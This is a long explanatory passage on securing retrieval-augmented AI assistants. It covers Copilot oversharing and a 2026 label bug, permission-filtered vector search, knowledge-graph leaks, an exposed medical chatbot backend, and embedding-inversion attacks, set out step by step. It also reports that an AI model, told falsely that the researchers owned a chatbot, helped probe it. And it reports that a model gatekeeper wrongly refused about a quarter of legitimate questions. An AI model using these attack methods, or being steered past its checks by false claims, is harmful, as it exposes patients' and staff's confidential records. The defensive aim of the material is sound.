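The fault lies in the permissions, as Microsoft argues, and removing the assistant would not correct them. But switching it on makes harm more likely. An organisation should review its permissions first, because otherwise its own decision will have increased the risk.

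### The label failure of February 2026

An organisation that cannot correct every permission in time may try labelling sensitive material to keep the assistant away from it. In Microsoft 365, staff or software can attach a sensitivity label such as "Confidential" to a file or email. An administrator can then write a data loss prevention rule that bars Copilot from processing anything with that label.

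Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) describes a test of such a rule when it was working. The author sent a labelled email about an invented Project Bunny and asked Copilot about it. Copilot replied that it could find an internal reference but could not disclose the content. That reply was harmless in the author's own mailbox, but a similar reply about a bank's suspicious activity report would reveal that the report exists.

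In early 2026 the rule stopped working for some emails. Customers reported the fault on 21 January. In notice CW1226324, dated 3 February, Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot Chat pick up labelled messages in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders appeared to be unaffected. By 10 February Microsoft was distributing a fix, which it expected to finish rolling out by 24 February. Bleeping Computer reported the failure first, and The Register covered it on 18 February.

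Microsoft distributed the fix about three weeks after the first reports, but the fault may have begun earlier. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros called for a report on whether it had always existed or came in with a later change. The fault cannot be older than the rule for emails, which Microsoft scheduled for preview in June 2025, so it lasted at most about eight months.

Microsoft told ITPro that users had written the emails themselves and that nobody gained access to anything they were not already authorised to see (*Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*). The notice also appeared on a support site for NHS staff in England. According to GMX, the NHS told the BBC that the emails would have stayed with their creators and that no patient information had been exposed.

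TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* calls Microsoft's defence true but beside the point, because the rule governed what the AI could process, not what the user could read. Suppose a hospital manager has sent a confidential email about a surgeon's drinking, and later asks Copilot to summarise the week's correspondence for a team newsletter. The manager may read the email, but the rule was there to keep it out of the newsletter. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* points out that sent messages presumably include the incoming emails they answer, so the folders may also have held other people's words.

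The damage stayed limited because Copilot still searched each mailbox only for people already entitled to read it. If the same fault had affected a labelled folder that all staff could open, Copilot could have summarised its contents for any of them. An organisation that labels an overshared folder without correcting its permissions depends entirely on the rule attached to the label.

Labels have other limits even when the software works. Bertram (2026), in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, explains that a label blocks Copilot only if the administrator has written a rule for it or chosen restrictive settings for the label. The rule misses unlabelled sensitive files, and anyone who could already open a labelled file still can. For email, the rule covers only messages sent since 1 January 2025.

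A stronger option is a label that encrypts a file and withholds the right to extract its text, so Copilot can't summarise the file anywhere. People can't copy from the file either, so this option suits a few documents better than a whole department's work.

### Finding and ranking what is open

Microsoft calls oversharing one of the most common risks of deploying Copilot, and publishes a guide to reducing it before and after launch. The first step is to take an inventory of existing permissions. Microsoft's *Get your organization's site permissions baseline with the snapshot report* describes a report that counts, for each site, the people who can reach its content, the files with their own permissions, and the sharing links. The first run takes up to five days. Another Microsoft report lists every site a chosen person can reach, a quick way to see what a new employee could find.

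Until recently, administrators could see which sites contained material shared with everyone, but not which files were shared. Microsoft's *New report on Everyone except external users* (2026) announced a list of the individual files in August. The inventory will also show sites that nobody has used for years. Microsoft advises locking or deleting these, which a bank can do once it has checked that it doesn't have to keep the records.

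The remaining sites need ranking because there will be too many to correct at once. Microsoft's report lists the sites with the most users first, but sharing a site with "Everyone except external users" does not raise its user count until people open the content. A folder that 12,000 employees can search may therefore appear with 15 users, near the bottom of the list. Whoever ranks the sites should look for such grants separately and count the whole staff for each one.

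A better measure counts the pairs of files and readers that should not exist:

unneeded pairs = files × (people who can read them − people who need to)

For example, a bank might have 12,000 staff and a deal folder of 300 files that all of them can open but only 15 need. That makes 300 × 11,985 = 3,595,500 unneeded pairs of person and file. An archive of 5,000 files with 30 unneeded readers has 150,000 such pairs, so the deal folder ranks first, with about 24 times as many. But a collection of 2,000 old training slides, open to everyone and useful to 200 people, ranks above both, with 2,000 × 11,800 = 23,600,000 pairs.

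The bank can correct this by multiplying each score by a sensitivity weight. In the table, harmless material has a weight of 0, ordinary internal papers 1, and records whose disclosure could be a crime 100. The merger has already been announced and completed, and the archive turns out to hold money-laundering investigations.

| Site | Unneeded pairs | Weight | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation archive | 150,000 | 100 | 15,000,000 |
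| Deal folder | 3,595,500 | 1 | 3,595,500 |
| Training slides | 23,600,000 | 0 | 0 |

The archive now comes first, as it would with any weight more than about 24 times the deal folder's. If the merger were still secret, the deal folder would also deserve a weight of 100, and its score of 359,550,000 would put it first again. The weights are a matter of judgement and can decide the order, so the bank's compliance department should set them for each type of record before anyone calculates the scores.

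The score is only a guide to the order of work. It counts 300 exposed files as 300 times worse than one, although a single valuation may contain everything a trader would want to know. It also leaves out the effort each fix takes. The bank may be able to close the deal folder by removing one group, whereas somebody has to check the archive's 30 extra readers one by one. Removing the group the same day makes sense, whatever the ranking.

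### Closing access and keeping it closed

While the bank corrects permissions, it can exclude the sites with the widest access from search. Microsoft's *Restrict discovery of SharePoint sites and content* describes a setting, Restricted Content Discovery, that keeps a site's files out of company-wide search and Copilot Chat. The change can take over a week on a site with more than 500,000 items. The setting does not change who may open a file, and Copilot can still summarise an excluded document that a user has open in Word. The setting is not available for OneDrive, where employees keep their own working files.

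Until this year, files from an excluded site could also appear in a person's Copilot results if that person had recently viewed, edited or shared them. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Restricted Content Discovery Gets a Makeover* (2026) reported in August that Microsoft was closing this gap in the setting.

Exclusion also stops Copilot from finding the files for people who need them. Microsoft warns that overusing it makes answers incomplete, and recommends it as a short-term measure until the organisation has tightened permissions. For the deal folder, the bank can immediately apply a lasting fix called restricted access control, a setting that limits a site to one named group and overrides any wider permissions. This would reduce the 3,595,500 unneeded pairs to zero, and Copilot could still find the files for the 15 team members. The investigation archive belongs in the investigators' own system,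 and exclusion can keep it out of Copilot's search until the bank has moved it.

During a trial, an organisation can limit Copilot's search to a list of up to 100 approved SharePoint sites. This is safer than excluding only sites with known problems, because sites that nobody has examined stay out of the search. Microsoft advises lifting the restriction once proper controls are in place.

Old sharing links need separate attention. Company-wide links have no expiry date by default, according to Microsoft's *Set expiration policies for "People in your organization" sharing links*. Since spring 2026, administrators have been able to set one, with a minimum of seven days. Topedia's *SharePoint and OneDrive now support expiration policies* reports that a new limit applies only to links created afterwards, so the bank still has to find and delete the old ones. It can slow the creation of new company-wide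 links by making links open to named people by default and by hiding the "Everyone except external users" group from the staff sharing menu.

Permissions will widen again as people change jobs and start projects, so the review has to be repeated. Microsoft recommends running the full inventory every quarter and the reports on recent sharing every month. Microsoft's *Initiate site access reviews for Data access governance reports* describes how administrators can then ask each site's owner to check who has access. The owner usually knows who needs the files, while an administrator may know little more than how many files there are. Administrators can customise the emailed request so that owners do not mistake it for a scam.

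Administrators can start no more than 1,000 of these reviews a month from the main permissions report. A hypothetical bank with 6,000 sites would need six months to cover them all, which is another reason to start with the highest scores. Some owners will have left and others will ignore the email, leaving their reviews pending. The bank should set a deadline, then restrict any sites still unreviewed to a small group and let anyone else who needs the files request access.

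## Making the search obey each person's permissions

Once an organisation corrects its permissions, its software must apply them to every question. For the clinician in the imaginary hospital, the software must find the five chunks closest to her question among the 2,000 she may read and ignore the other 998,000. The hospital could give each role its own index, the structure a vector store uses to find close matches quickly. Or it could keep one shared index and either filter during the search, filter the results afterwards, or pass everything to the model with an instruction to withhold what she may not see.

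### Four places to check

If each role has its own index, a billing clerk's search cannot return a clinical note, because the billing index contains none. But a chunk that eight roles may read takes up space in eight indexes. In *HONEYBEE*, Zhong, Lentz and colleagues (2025) simulated organisations with 1,000 users and 100 roles. One index per role took 3.5 to 7 times as much memory as a single shared index, and one index for every combination of roles that users held took up to 408 times as much.

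Role-based access control is efficient because most organisations have far fewer roles than employees and seldom redefine those roles. But the clinician's permission depends on which 100 patients she treats, which the role "physician" doesn't specify. To capture that with roles alone, every clinician would need her own. If the hospital has 4,000 clinicians with 100 patients each (an illustrative number), their indexes would hold 8,000,000 chunks, eight times the corpus, and would change with every admission. The hospital can still use roles to set which kinds of record she may search, and use her current patient list to limit the search to those patients.

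The second option keeps one index and tags each chunk with facts such as the patient's number and the type of record. The database then considers only chunks whose tags match the clinician's permissions. This is hard to do in a vector store. HNSW, a common type of index, links each chunk to a few similar ones, and the search moves from link to link towards the question. If each chunk has 32 links and the clinician may read one chunk in 500, an average chunk has 32/500 = 0.064 links to permitted chunks, so a search that follows only those links soon has none left to follow. The database has to pass through forbidden chunks without returning them, or add many more links.

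In *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*, Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026) tested two versions of ACORN, an index built for filtered searches. The simpler version found less than 40 per cent of the closest matches the user was permitted to see, and the other found 94 to 97 per cent. Missing permitted items doesn't expose any records, but it can harm a patient if, for example, the search misses an allergy.

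For the clinician, it is easier to filter before searching. Han and colleagues found that comparing the question with every item is faster than using an HNSW index when a collection has fewer than about 2,600 to 3,000 items. The clinician's 2,000 chunks fall below that range, so the database can look them up by patient number and compare the question with all of them. This finds the true five closest chunks and needs no special index.

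Filtering afterwards means searching all 1,000,000 chunks and then discarding the forbidden ones. For a general question like the earlier one about warfarin reactions, the nearest five chunks would include only 0.01 permitted ones on average, so about 99 in 100 such questions would return nothing. To collect five permitted chunks, the database would have to fetch about 2,500. She would get better results by naming Maria Keller in her question, because Keller's chunks would then rank near the top.

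Like a refusal, a short list of results can reveal that forbidden material exists. A billing clerk who receives two results instead of the usual five can infer that three forbidden chunks matched. The search should therefore continue until it has five permitted chunks. This adds little time when people may read much of the corpus. In one of Zhong and colleagues' simulations, users could read 28.5 per cent of the items on average, and filtering after the search was about as fast as using separate role indexes, which took seven times the memory.

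If the software removes the chunks a person isn't allowed to see before it builds the prompt, they cannot appear in the answer, even if the model misinterprets its instructions or someone tricks it into ignoring them. Instructing the model to withhold those chunks requires no change to the search, but they leave the database before the model receives the instruction, possibly for another company's servers, and copies may remain in logs. In the *PrivacyBench* tests, such an instruction reduced leakage but did not end it.

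| Where the hospital checks | Chunks stored | Chunks examined or fetched for a general question | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate index per clinician | 8,000,000 | At most her 2,000 | Copies go out of date |
| Filter before or during the search | 1,000,000 | Her 2,000, if compared one by one | Missing or wrong tags; missed records in some indexes |
| Filter after the search | 1,000,000 | About 2,500 | Empty or short results |
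| Instruction to the model | 1,000,000 | 5, nearly all forbidden | The model repeats what it was told to withhold |

Any filter must also depend on who is asking. AWS's *Security and access control*, which covers Amazon's DynamoDB database, describes a search permission that applies to a whole vector index. If the assistant logs in to such a database with its own account, that account may be able to search every patient's chunks. The assistant's server should then build the filter from the clinician's verified login. It should not let the model write the filter from the conversation, because a user could claim to be another doctor.

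### Storage against search time

Han and colleagues measure the burden of a shared index with an inflation factor, rounded up to a whole number:

inflation factor = chunks in the index / chunks in the index that the person may read

For the clinician this is 1,000,000 / 2,000 = 500. An index that contained only her chunks would have a factor of 1.

The factor matters because an HNSW search keeps a shortlist of candidates, typically five to ten times as long as the list of results. For five results from an index of her own chunks, a shortlist of 50 would do. In the shared index it has to be 500 times as long, or 25,000, to contain as many permitted candidates. Han and colleagues fitted a formula to search times on one computer:

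cost = 0.0821 × log₂(chunks in the index) + 0.1159 × shortlist length + 2.311

This gives about 9 for an index of her own chunks and about 2,900 for the shared index, or roughly 320 times as much. The ratio is rough, since the formula comes from one setup and a shortlist of 25,000 is unusually long. The hospital can search faster by keeping separate indexes, but it would then have to store the corpus eight times over instead of once.

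Several systems look for a compromise. HoneyBee, which Zhong and colleagues built, groups roles into overlapping indexes and duplicates items where this saves the most search time within a memory limit. It still filters out forbidden items within each index. Its best result was for searches returning 100 items in a simulated organisation where permissions followed a hierarchy of departments. It was 13.5 times as fast as searching a single shared index and filtering the results afterwards, and used 1.24 times the memory. For searches returning ten items, it was about six times as fast and used 1.4 times the memory. When Zhong and colleagues assigned permissions at random, it was only 1.3 times as fast and used 1.9 times the memory.

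Another system, SIEVE, studies past searches and builds extra indexes for the filters that would benefit most. VEDA, Han and colleagues' design, divides the items into blocks by permission, so that exactly the same roles may read every item in a block. It can then copy a block that both physicians and nurses may read into the physicians' index, which uses extra storage but adds nothing physicians may not read. Or it can merge that block with the physicians-only block, which uses no extra storage but makes nurses' searches go through items nurses may not read.

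VEDA searches the fully permitted blocks first. When the search is for the five closest matches (k = 5), VEDA searches a mixed index more deeply only if that index might contain a closer match than the fifth-best found so far. This avoided the deeper search on at least 68 per cent of visits to mixed indexes.

When each user had one role and storage was limited to 1.1 times the size of the data, VEDA was on average 2.24 to 5.60 times as fast as SIEVE across three datasets, and 8.69 to 42.61 times as fast as HoneyBee. Its lead over SIEVE largely disappeared for users with several roles, who could often read most of the data. For these users, Han and colleagues added a shared index to VEDA and used it for the broadest searches.

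VEDA's inventors ran these tests themselves, with computer-generated permissions for 64 to 87 roles and 100 queries per workload. They measured speed and completeness, not leakage. All three systems discard forbidden items before returning results, so choosing the fastest would not make a hospital's records more confidential. The clinician doesn't need any of them, because her 2,000 chunks are quick to compare one by one. They are more useful to a bank where a single role may search several hundred thousand chunks.

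### Separating users by geometry

Some researchers have tried to build permissions into the embeddings. In the simplest version, each access policy has a secret rotation, R. A trusted server applies R to every embedding under that policy before sending the embeddings to an outside database, and to the question embeddings of people who hold the policy. Applying the same rotation to a question embedding q and a chunk embedding c preserves their similarity, since (Rq)·(Rc) = q·c, so permitted chunks rank as before. Chunks under other policies have different rotations, so their similarity to the question falls close to zero.

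Another version adds a block of extra numbers, called an anchor, to each embedding. Chunks under the same policy share an anchor, and anchors for different policies are orthogonal. If the embeddings have length 1 and the anchor has length M, a question scores at least (M² − 1)/(M² + 1) against any chunk under its own policy and at most 1/(M² + 1) against any other. Every permitted chunk therefore ranks above every forbidden one when M² exceeds 2.

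Nouyep, Puys and Salva (2026), in *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality*, tested three published methods and a combination of two of them. On 3,600 medical documents under nine policies, about 86 per cent of the chunks returned by an unfiltered search were forbidden. The geometric methods returned no forbidden chunks, and they found as many relevant permitted documents as a search that removed the forbidden ones first.

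The embeddings themselves were much less secure. Nouyep and colleagues assumed an attacker had obtained pairs of original and transformed embeddings for a policy they were not entitled to use. The attacker needed 200 to 400 pairs to undo the transformation well enough to reproduce 80 per cent of the original top-ten results, and 200 to 1,800 to forge questions that the database would answer as if they came from an authorised user. Combining two methods made neither attack substantially harder.

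Those attacks require a user to collude with the database provider, and forging questions also requires a way around the trusted server. But the provider could discover which chunks shared a policy without any pairs. A standard clustering program grouped the transformed embeddings by policy almost perfectly, scoring 0.97 to 1.00 on a scale where 0 is chance. If the provider learned that one chunk in a group came from the addiction clinic, it could infer that the others did too.

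Geometric separation can therefore keep forbidden chunks out of ordinary search results, but it does not make the stored embeddings confidential. It still needs an ordinary permission check, because the trusted server must decide whose policy to apply. With one policy per patient, the clinician's question would also need 100 transformations and 100 searches, while a filter on patient numbers gives her the same separation with one search.

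### A model as gatekeeper

*ARBITER* (Lorenzo, Drago and colleagues, 2025) tests a more careful way of relying on a language model to enforce permissions. The model is given a written description of the user's role and asked whether someone in that role should be asking the question. It checks the answer in a similar way before the user sees it. Administrators can change a role by rewriting its description, without relabelling documents or retraining a model.

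Lorenzo and colleagues tested the system on 603 spells from the game Dungeons & Dragons, where each class of character may use only certain spells. A wizard could ask about Fireball but not about a healing spell reserved for clerics and paladins. The correct response was to block 261 of the 389 test questions and allow the other 128. With the filter, the best of four small models made the right decision 85 per cent of the time, compared with 42 to 46 per cent for models without it.

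At that rate, the hospital's 50,000 monthly questions would produce 7,500 wrong decisions. The reported precision and recall imply that the system wrongly allowed about 24 of the 261 forbidden questions (9 per cent) and wrongly blocked about 35 of the 128 legitimate ones (27 per cent). If the hospital's questions had the same mix as the test, roughly 3,000 of the errors would allow forbidden questions and 4,500 would block legitimate ones.

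But two-thirds of the test questions were forbidden, a higher share than is likely in a hospital. If only 5 per cent were forbidden (an illustrative figure), the same error rates would produce about 230 cases of wrongful access a month and 13,000 cases of staff being refused information they were entitled to. The total would be well above 7,500.

Lorenzo and colleagues compared their system, ARBITER, with a conventional filter that matched the user's role against labels on the documents. With the same model writing the answers, the filter was right 91 per cent of the time, six percentage points more than ARBITER. The difference came mostly from forbidden questions, of which the filter wrongly allowed only about five and ARBITER 24. The two wrongly refused about the same number of questions. Some of the filter's leaks came from the model's knowledge of a famous game, and a model that had never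 trained on the hospital's records could not leak them in this way.

Larger models would probably make fewer mistakes than the ones in this test, which had to be small enough to run on a company's own computers. But the hospital's rule depends on whether the clinician is treating Martin Keller, and even a larger model couldn't tell that from a question, though it can work out from general knowledge that wizards cast Fireball. Software would have to look that up in the appointment system, and it could then apply the rule without a model. A model might still be useful as a second check, for example to catch a sensitive chunk with the wrong label, if the hospital could tolerate its refusals.

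### Permissions that change during the day

A filter that works correctly can still apply outdated permissions. Suppose the hospital copies its care-team lists into the vector store at 2 a.m. each night, and at 9 a.m. the clinician hands Maria Keller's care to a colleague. For the next 17 hours, the clinician can still search Maria's record, and the colleague can't search it to find her warfarin dose. Copying the lists every hour would shorten this delay but not remove it.

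The hospital can avoid the delay by keeping the patient's number on each chunk and looking up the clinician's patient list when she asks a question. A handover then takes effect at the next question, with no change to the vector store. If the hospital instead tagged each chunk with its permitted readers, it would have to update all 20 of Maria's chunks, and if it kept an index for each clinician, it would have to move them from one index to another.

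Some permissions belong in tags on the chunk, such as whether a patient has consented to the sharing of addiction records. These permissions can change, so the database must be able to update them promptly. *Accurate and Efficient Metadata Filtering in Pinecone's Serverless Vector Database* (Ingber and Liberty, 2025) describes databases in which tags can change independently of the vector index, so withdrawing consent need not require rebuilding the index. Indexes built around permissions are harder to keep current. Zhong and colleagues report that HoneyBee can handle changes efficiently, but Han and colleagues say that keeping VEDA up to date as permissions are revoked is still an open problem.

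A live lookup can fail too. If the care-team system is down, the assistant should not search patient records, because an old list could be wrong for any patient, but the emergency override should stay available. Text retrieved earlier can also expose a record. If the clinician returns in the afternoon to a conversation she began before the handover, Maria's chunks may still be in it. The software should recheck the user's access to the source of every chunk before it sends the conversation back to the model, and do the same before it reuses a saved answer.

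### Searches that follow links

Some assistants combine vector search with a knowledge graph, a map of the people, organisations and systems that appear in the documents. This helps with questions that no single document answers. The assistant first finds the chunks closest to the question, then picks out the names in them and follows links from those names to other documents. If the permission filter covers only the first step, the second can retrieve documents the user isn't allowed to see.

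Suppose the clinician asks about Maria Keller's follow-up care. The search finds Maria's discharge letter, which the clinician is allowed to read and which mentions Dr Brandt. The graph links Dr Brandt to every letter that names him, including one about Martin Keller's HIV treatment. The assistant passes that letter to the model as background, although the vector search would have excluded it.

Thornton (2026), in *Retrieval Pivot Attacks in Hybrid RAG*, measured how often this happens. In a simulated system that four organisations shared, 334 of 350 ordinary questions (95 per cent) retrieved at least one forbidden item. On average, 16 of the roughly 110 items retrieved per question were forbidden. Vector search with a filter retrieved none on the same questions. The 95 per cent rate fell to 69.5 per cent on 50,000 emails from the collapsed energy company Enron, and to 8.5 per cent on sections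 of annual reports from 20 companies.

These rates depend heavily on how often the same names recur. Thornton also drew the boundaries in the real collections, and labelled parts of the public annual reports as if they were secret. A hospital would have to test its own graph to learn its rate, but it should expect many links because the same doctors, wards and drugs appear in thousands of records.

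Removing the most obvious shared names would not solve the problem. Staff names were the most common kind of recognised link in the simulation, but about half of the leaks from ordinary questions came through something else, such as a date or a sum of money. A better embedding model does not help either. When Thornton substituted one, the leak rate for ordinary questions rose from 95 to 99 per cent, because the chunks it found mentioned more names for the graph search to follow.

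Checking permission at every step reduced the leak rate to zero in all three collections, with no noticeable delay. Limiting the number of linked items is a poor substitute. In the simulation, a limit of 25 items also stopped the leaks, but only because the search ended before it reached any forbidden documents. With a limit of 50, about two-thirds of the questions that Thornton designed to cause leaks succeeded.

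Thornton also gave several models the forbidden material to see how much reached their answers. Scores for how far names from that material appeared in the answers ranged from 0.03 to 0.32, depending on the model and the documents. The models left much of the material out, but the hospital would be relying on them to do so every time.

The count of zero leaks covers documents but not everything else in the graph. Thornton's measure does not count shared names as leaks, but the system can pass each name to the model with its three main relationships. In a hospital, one of these could be "Martin Keller attends the HIV clinic". The hospital should therefore attach permissions to relationships as well as documents.

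### Permitted facts that reveal a forbidden one

A search can also disclose a secret when the user is allowed to read everything it returns. Suppose a booking clerk at the hospital is allowed to see that a patient has an appointment with Dr Lindqvist every three months, and to read the staff directory, which lists Dr Lindqvist as the head of the HIV clinic. She could put the two facts together herself, but she would need a reason to look. If she asks the assistant why the patient comes in so often, it may retrieve both facts and answer that the patient is being treated for HIV.

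The filter worked correctly here, because it checks each chunk separately. Nobody could review every combination in advance, because the clinician's 2,000 chunks form 1,999,000 pairs and more than 1.3 billion groups of three. Reviewing kinds of record is more practical. If the hospital has ten kinds, they form only 45 pairs, and a privacy officer can decide which pairs the assistant should not combine for which staff.

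That rule can stop the assistant from drawing the conclusion in a single answer, but the clerk can still ask about the appointment on Monday and the doctor on Tuesday. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "mosaic disclosure" in describing a defence against leaks that build up over a series of questions. Of the 56 papers it reviewed whose main contribution was a defence, only two aimed to protect against attacks spread over many questions or records. One tracks the evidence used across a user's questions. The other replaces the original records with a synthetic collection, which would not help a clerk who needs real appointment times.

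To track questions, the assistant would need to keep a history of what each employee has learned. That history would itself be sensitive, and it would omit anything they had read elsewhere. The clerk could also infer from a refusal on Tuesday that the doctor's specialty was the missing piece.

The hospital can protect the most sensitive cases more simply by changing what the permitted records contain. The clerk needs a time, a room and a doctor's name to book an appointment, but not the doctor's specialty. If her version of the directory lists Dr Lindqvist under "outpatient medicine", along with 40 other doctors, combining it with the appointment reveals very little.

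## Protecting the vector store, the logs and the web application

A permission filter on search does not protect stored text that someone can read without searching. In *When RAG Chatbots Expose Their Backend*, Madrid-García and Rujas (2026) describe a live medical chatbot for patients whose stored text any visitor could read with an ordinary web browser. They withheld the chatbot's name and the disease it covers, partly to reduce the risk of misuse.

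### What a browser revealed

Madrid-García and Rujas first had an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, probe the chatbot through a browser and suggest where it might be leaking. They then checked each suggestion by hand with Chrome's built-in developer tools, which show the messages the browser exchanges with a website. They typed an ordinary question, read the messages, and sent further requests to the addresses they found there. They never logged in, and they reported only what they could reproduce by hand.

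The chatbot mostly deflected requests for its system prompt, the standing instructions from its developers. But visitors could read the prompt without tricking the model, because it passed through their own browsers in readable form with every question. The same message contained the name of the embedding model, the retrieval settings, the vector store's internal address, and an empty field for the store's access key.

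Other requests returned all eight source documents as chunks, which a visitor could join to rebuild the full text. One address returned the 1,000 most recent conversations, which covered several months and languages, each with the patient's question, the answer and the time. Just typing in the question box made the site send back earlier visitors' questions.

The eight documents were education materials and scientific articles, not medical records, so the only health data exposed were the patients' own questions. The records of these questions contained no direct identifiers, but people ask a chatbot about symptoms and doubts that they might hide from a doctor, and the details may be enough for a relative to recognise them. The chatbot's published description said that it did not store personal information or chat histories, and patients had no way of finding out that this was untrue.

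Madrid-García and Rujas reported the faults to the developers in April 2026, and the chatbot went offline for repairs. Because the case is anonymous, outsiders can't check it, and one case doesn't show how common such faults are. A similar fault has appeared in at least one widely available product. *AnythingLLM Exposes Vector Database API Key to Unauthenticated Users*, by the security vendor PointGuard AI, describes how AnythingLLM, a program for building such assistants, gave visitors the key to its vector store through a setup address that required no login. Version 1.10.0 fixed the fault, and PointGuard AI reports no confirmed exploitation.

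Testing the audited chatbot only by asking it questions would have missed nearly all the important problems. The fixes are ordinary web engineering. The instructions, settings and keys should stay on the server, which should send the browser only the answer and its citations. Members of the public may not need an account to ask a question, but every URL that returns raw documents, settings or past conversations needs a login and a check of the user's role.

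A hospital can repeat the manual stage of the audit before launch. A tester asks a question with the developer tools open, reads everything that comes back, then repeats each request without a login and with a colleague's login. Attackers can get the same help from AI that Madrid-García and Rujas had. The two researchers falsely told Claude that they had built the chatbot, and it refused none of their requests.

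### Vector stores open to the internet

Some vector stores answer requests from anyone on the internet, so an intruder may not need to go through the website. In April 2025 the security company UpGuard found 1,170 internet-facing servers running Chroma, a popular vector store, and 406 of them (35 per cent) returned data without a login.

One unsecured Chroma database, belonging to the Russian chatbot company My Jedai, exposed the email addresses and survey answers of more than 500 people in a programme run by the design platform Canva, according to SC Media's *Unsecured My Jedai AI chatbot database leaks certain Canva creator info*. Canva said its own accounts and platform were unaffected because the data was held by an outside company. A hospital's inventory of vector stores therefore has to include any that contractors have filled with its records.

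Later scans suggest that the problem has continued. FoxxeLabs' *2 Million Hosts Exposed* cites TrendAI Research's count of 2,500 Chroma servers exposed to the internet between September and December 2025. That count covers reachable servers whether or not they required a login, so it is not comparable with UpGuard's 406. LeakIX's *What We Found Scanning the Internet in 2026* (2026) reports that its scans cover several other vector stores, and that anyone on the internet could search one collection of uranium mining documents. The security vendor Orca Security partly blames a habit of experimenting first, which has left in use many vector databases that nobody meant to keep.

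A password does not always protect a vector store. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-26190* describes a flaw in Milvus, another popular vector store. Versions before 2.5.27 and 2.6.10 accepted every kind of command without a login on a monitoring port that was open by default. In May 2026, ThaiCERT's *Critical ChromaDB Vulnerability Could Allow Attackers to Take Over Servers* warned of a flaw that let outsiders run their own programs on exposed Chroma servers without logging in.

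The hospital should therefore put its vector store on a private network that only the assistant's server can reach, and require a login there too. UpGuard's *The Force that Surrounds Us* gives much the same advice for databases. Encrypting the disk protects the records if someone steals the drive, but not if a port is left open, because a running database decrypts the data for anyone whose requests it accepts.

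### Recovering text from embeddings

The hospital might try to limit the damage from a break-in by keeping only embeddings in the vector store and the text of the chunks somewhere else. This works only if a thief can't turn the embeddings back into text. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, showed that a thief often can. Their attacker has a stolen embedding e, can use the embedding model φ that produced it, and looks for the text x that maximises

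cos(φ(x), e),

the cosine similarity between the two embeddings. Nobody could try every possible text, so the attack improves a guess in steps:

1. A language model trained on pairs of texts and embeddings makes a first guess from the stolen embedding.
2. The attacker runs the guess through the embedding model.
3. The attacker compares the result with the stolen embedding.
4. A second trained model uses the difference to correct the guess, and the attacker returns to step 2.

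In one example, the hidden sentence described Nabo Gass, a German painter born on 25 August 1954 in Ebingen. The first guess had the right name but the wrong birth date and place (11 August 1974 in Erlangen), and its similarity was 0.85. The second had the right year and a similarity of 0.99. The third lacked only a comma, and the fourth was exact.

The best version of the attack recovered 92 per cent of 32-token passages exactly. A token is a word or part of one, and 32 tokens make about 24 words. Morris and colleagues also tested the attack on extracts of the same length from clinical notes containing at least one name. The names were invented because the public collection has the real ones removed. The attack recovered 89 per cent of full names and reproduced 26 per cent of the extracts exactly. Many of the other reconstructions were close, including one that changed the surname Arntson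 to Arpson. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) largely reproduced the original results on text similar to the training data.

Longer passages are harder to recover from their embeddings. Using an OpenAI embedding model, Morris and colleagues recovered 61 per cent of passages exactly at about 32 tokens, but only 8 per cent at about 81 tokens, although the recovered text still scored 84 out of 100 for word overlap with the original. On three collections of medical text, with passages averaging about 125 to 128 tokens, the overlap score was 59 to 65. A 300-word chunk has about 400 tokens, far more than they tested. A thief would probably not recover a whole discharge letter word for word, but a name and a diagnosis could be enough to do harm.

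Newer embedding models have not removed the risk. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) applied the same method to two current commercial models, using texts of 60 to 80 characters. With OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, they recovered 47.4 per cent of health-related prompts exactly, ignoring capitalisation, but only 14.4 per cent of Wikipedia passages. Training the attack for that model took about 62 hours on five graphics processors.

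The health prompts came from a public collection of chatbot instructions, and many may follow stock patterns that are easy to guess. Elaasar and Lopes did not measure how often the attack would guess the prompts without the embedding. Their result does not transfer to clinical notes, but it is more relevant to the short questions patients type into a chatbot. If an assistant embeds and stores those questions, they may be easier to recover than the records it searches.

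These attacks all use the original embedding model, so a hospital might make them harder by keeping its choice of model secret. The audited chatbot, however, sent the name of its embedding model to every visitor's browser. *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) showed that an attacker can identify even a secret model when the documents are public. The attacker puts the same questions to the real system and to several candidate models running on a copy of the documents, then rules out any model that retrieves different documents from those the real system retrieves. This wouldn't work on private patient records, because the attacker has no copy of them.

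*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents vec2vec, a method that learns to translate stolen embeddings into those of a model the attacker does have, without the original model or any matching texts. It relies on different embedding models arranging meanings in similar patterns. During training, the translated embeddings must look like genuine ones, keep the distances between texts, and return to their original values when translated back. Training on 50,000 embeddings from the unknown model worked almost as well as training on a million, but 10,000 were far too few for accurate translation. The imaginary hospital's store holds a million embeddings.

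With the best pair of models, Jha and colleagues extracted some information from 80 per cent of a sample of 50 Enron emails. Their standard was loose, because an email counted if another AI model judged that the reconstruction revealed anything about it. They also tried to infer diseases from the embeddings of 8,192 patient records, with ten guesses for each. At least one guess was right for 9 to 36 per cent of records when the models were built on different bases, and for up to 90 per cent when they were built on the same base. With the same base, skipping the translation worked even better.

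For now, an attacker without the original model recovers much less text, but inversion methods are becoming easier to apply. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) presents a correction model that doesn't need retraining for each new embedding model. The review *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes an attack that uses the connections between several retrieved results instead of treating each embedding separately. That could matter for a patient whose records are stored as 20 chunks that repeat the same name and diagnosis.

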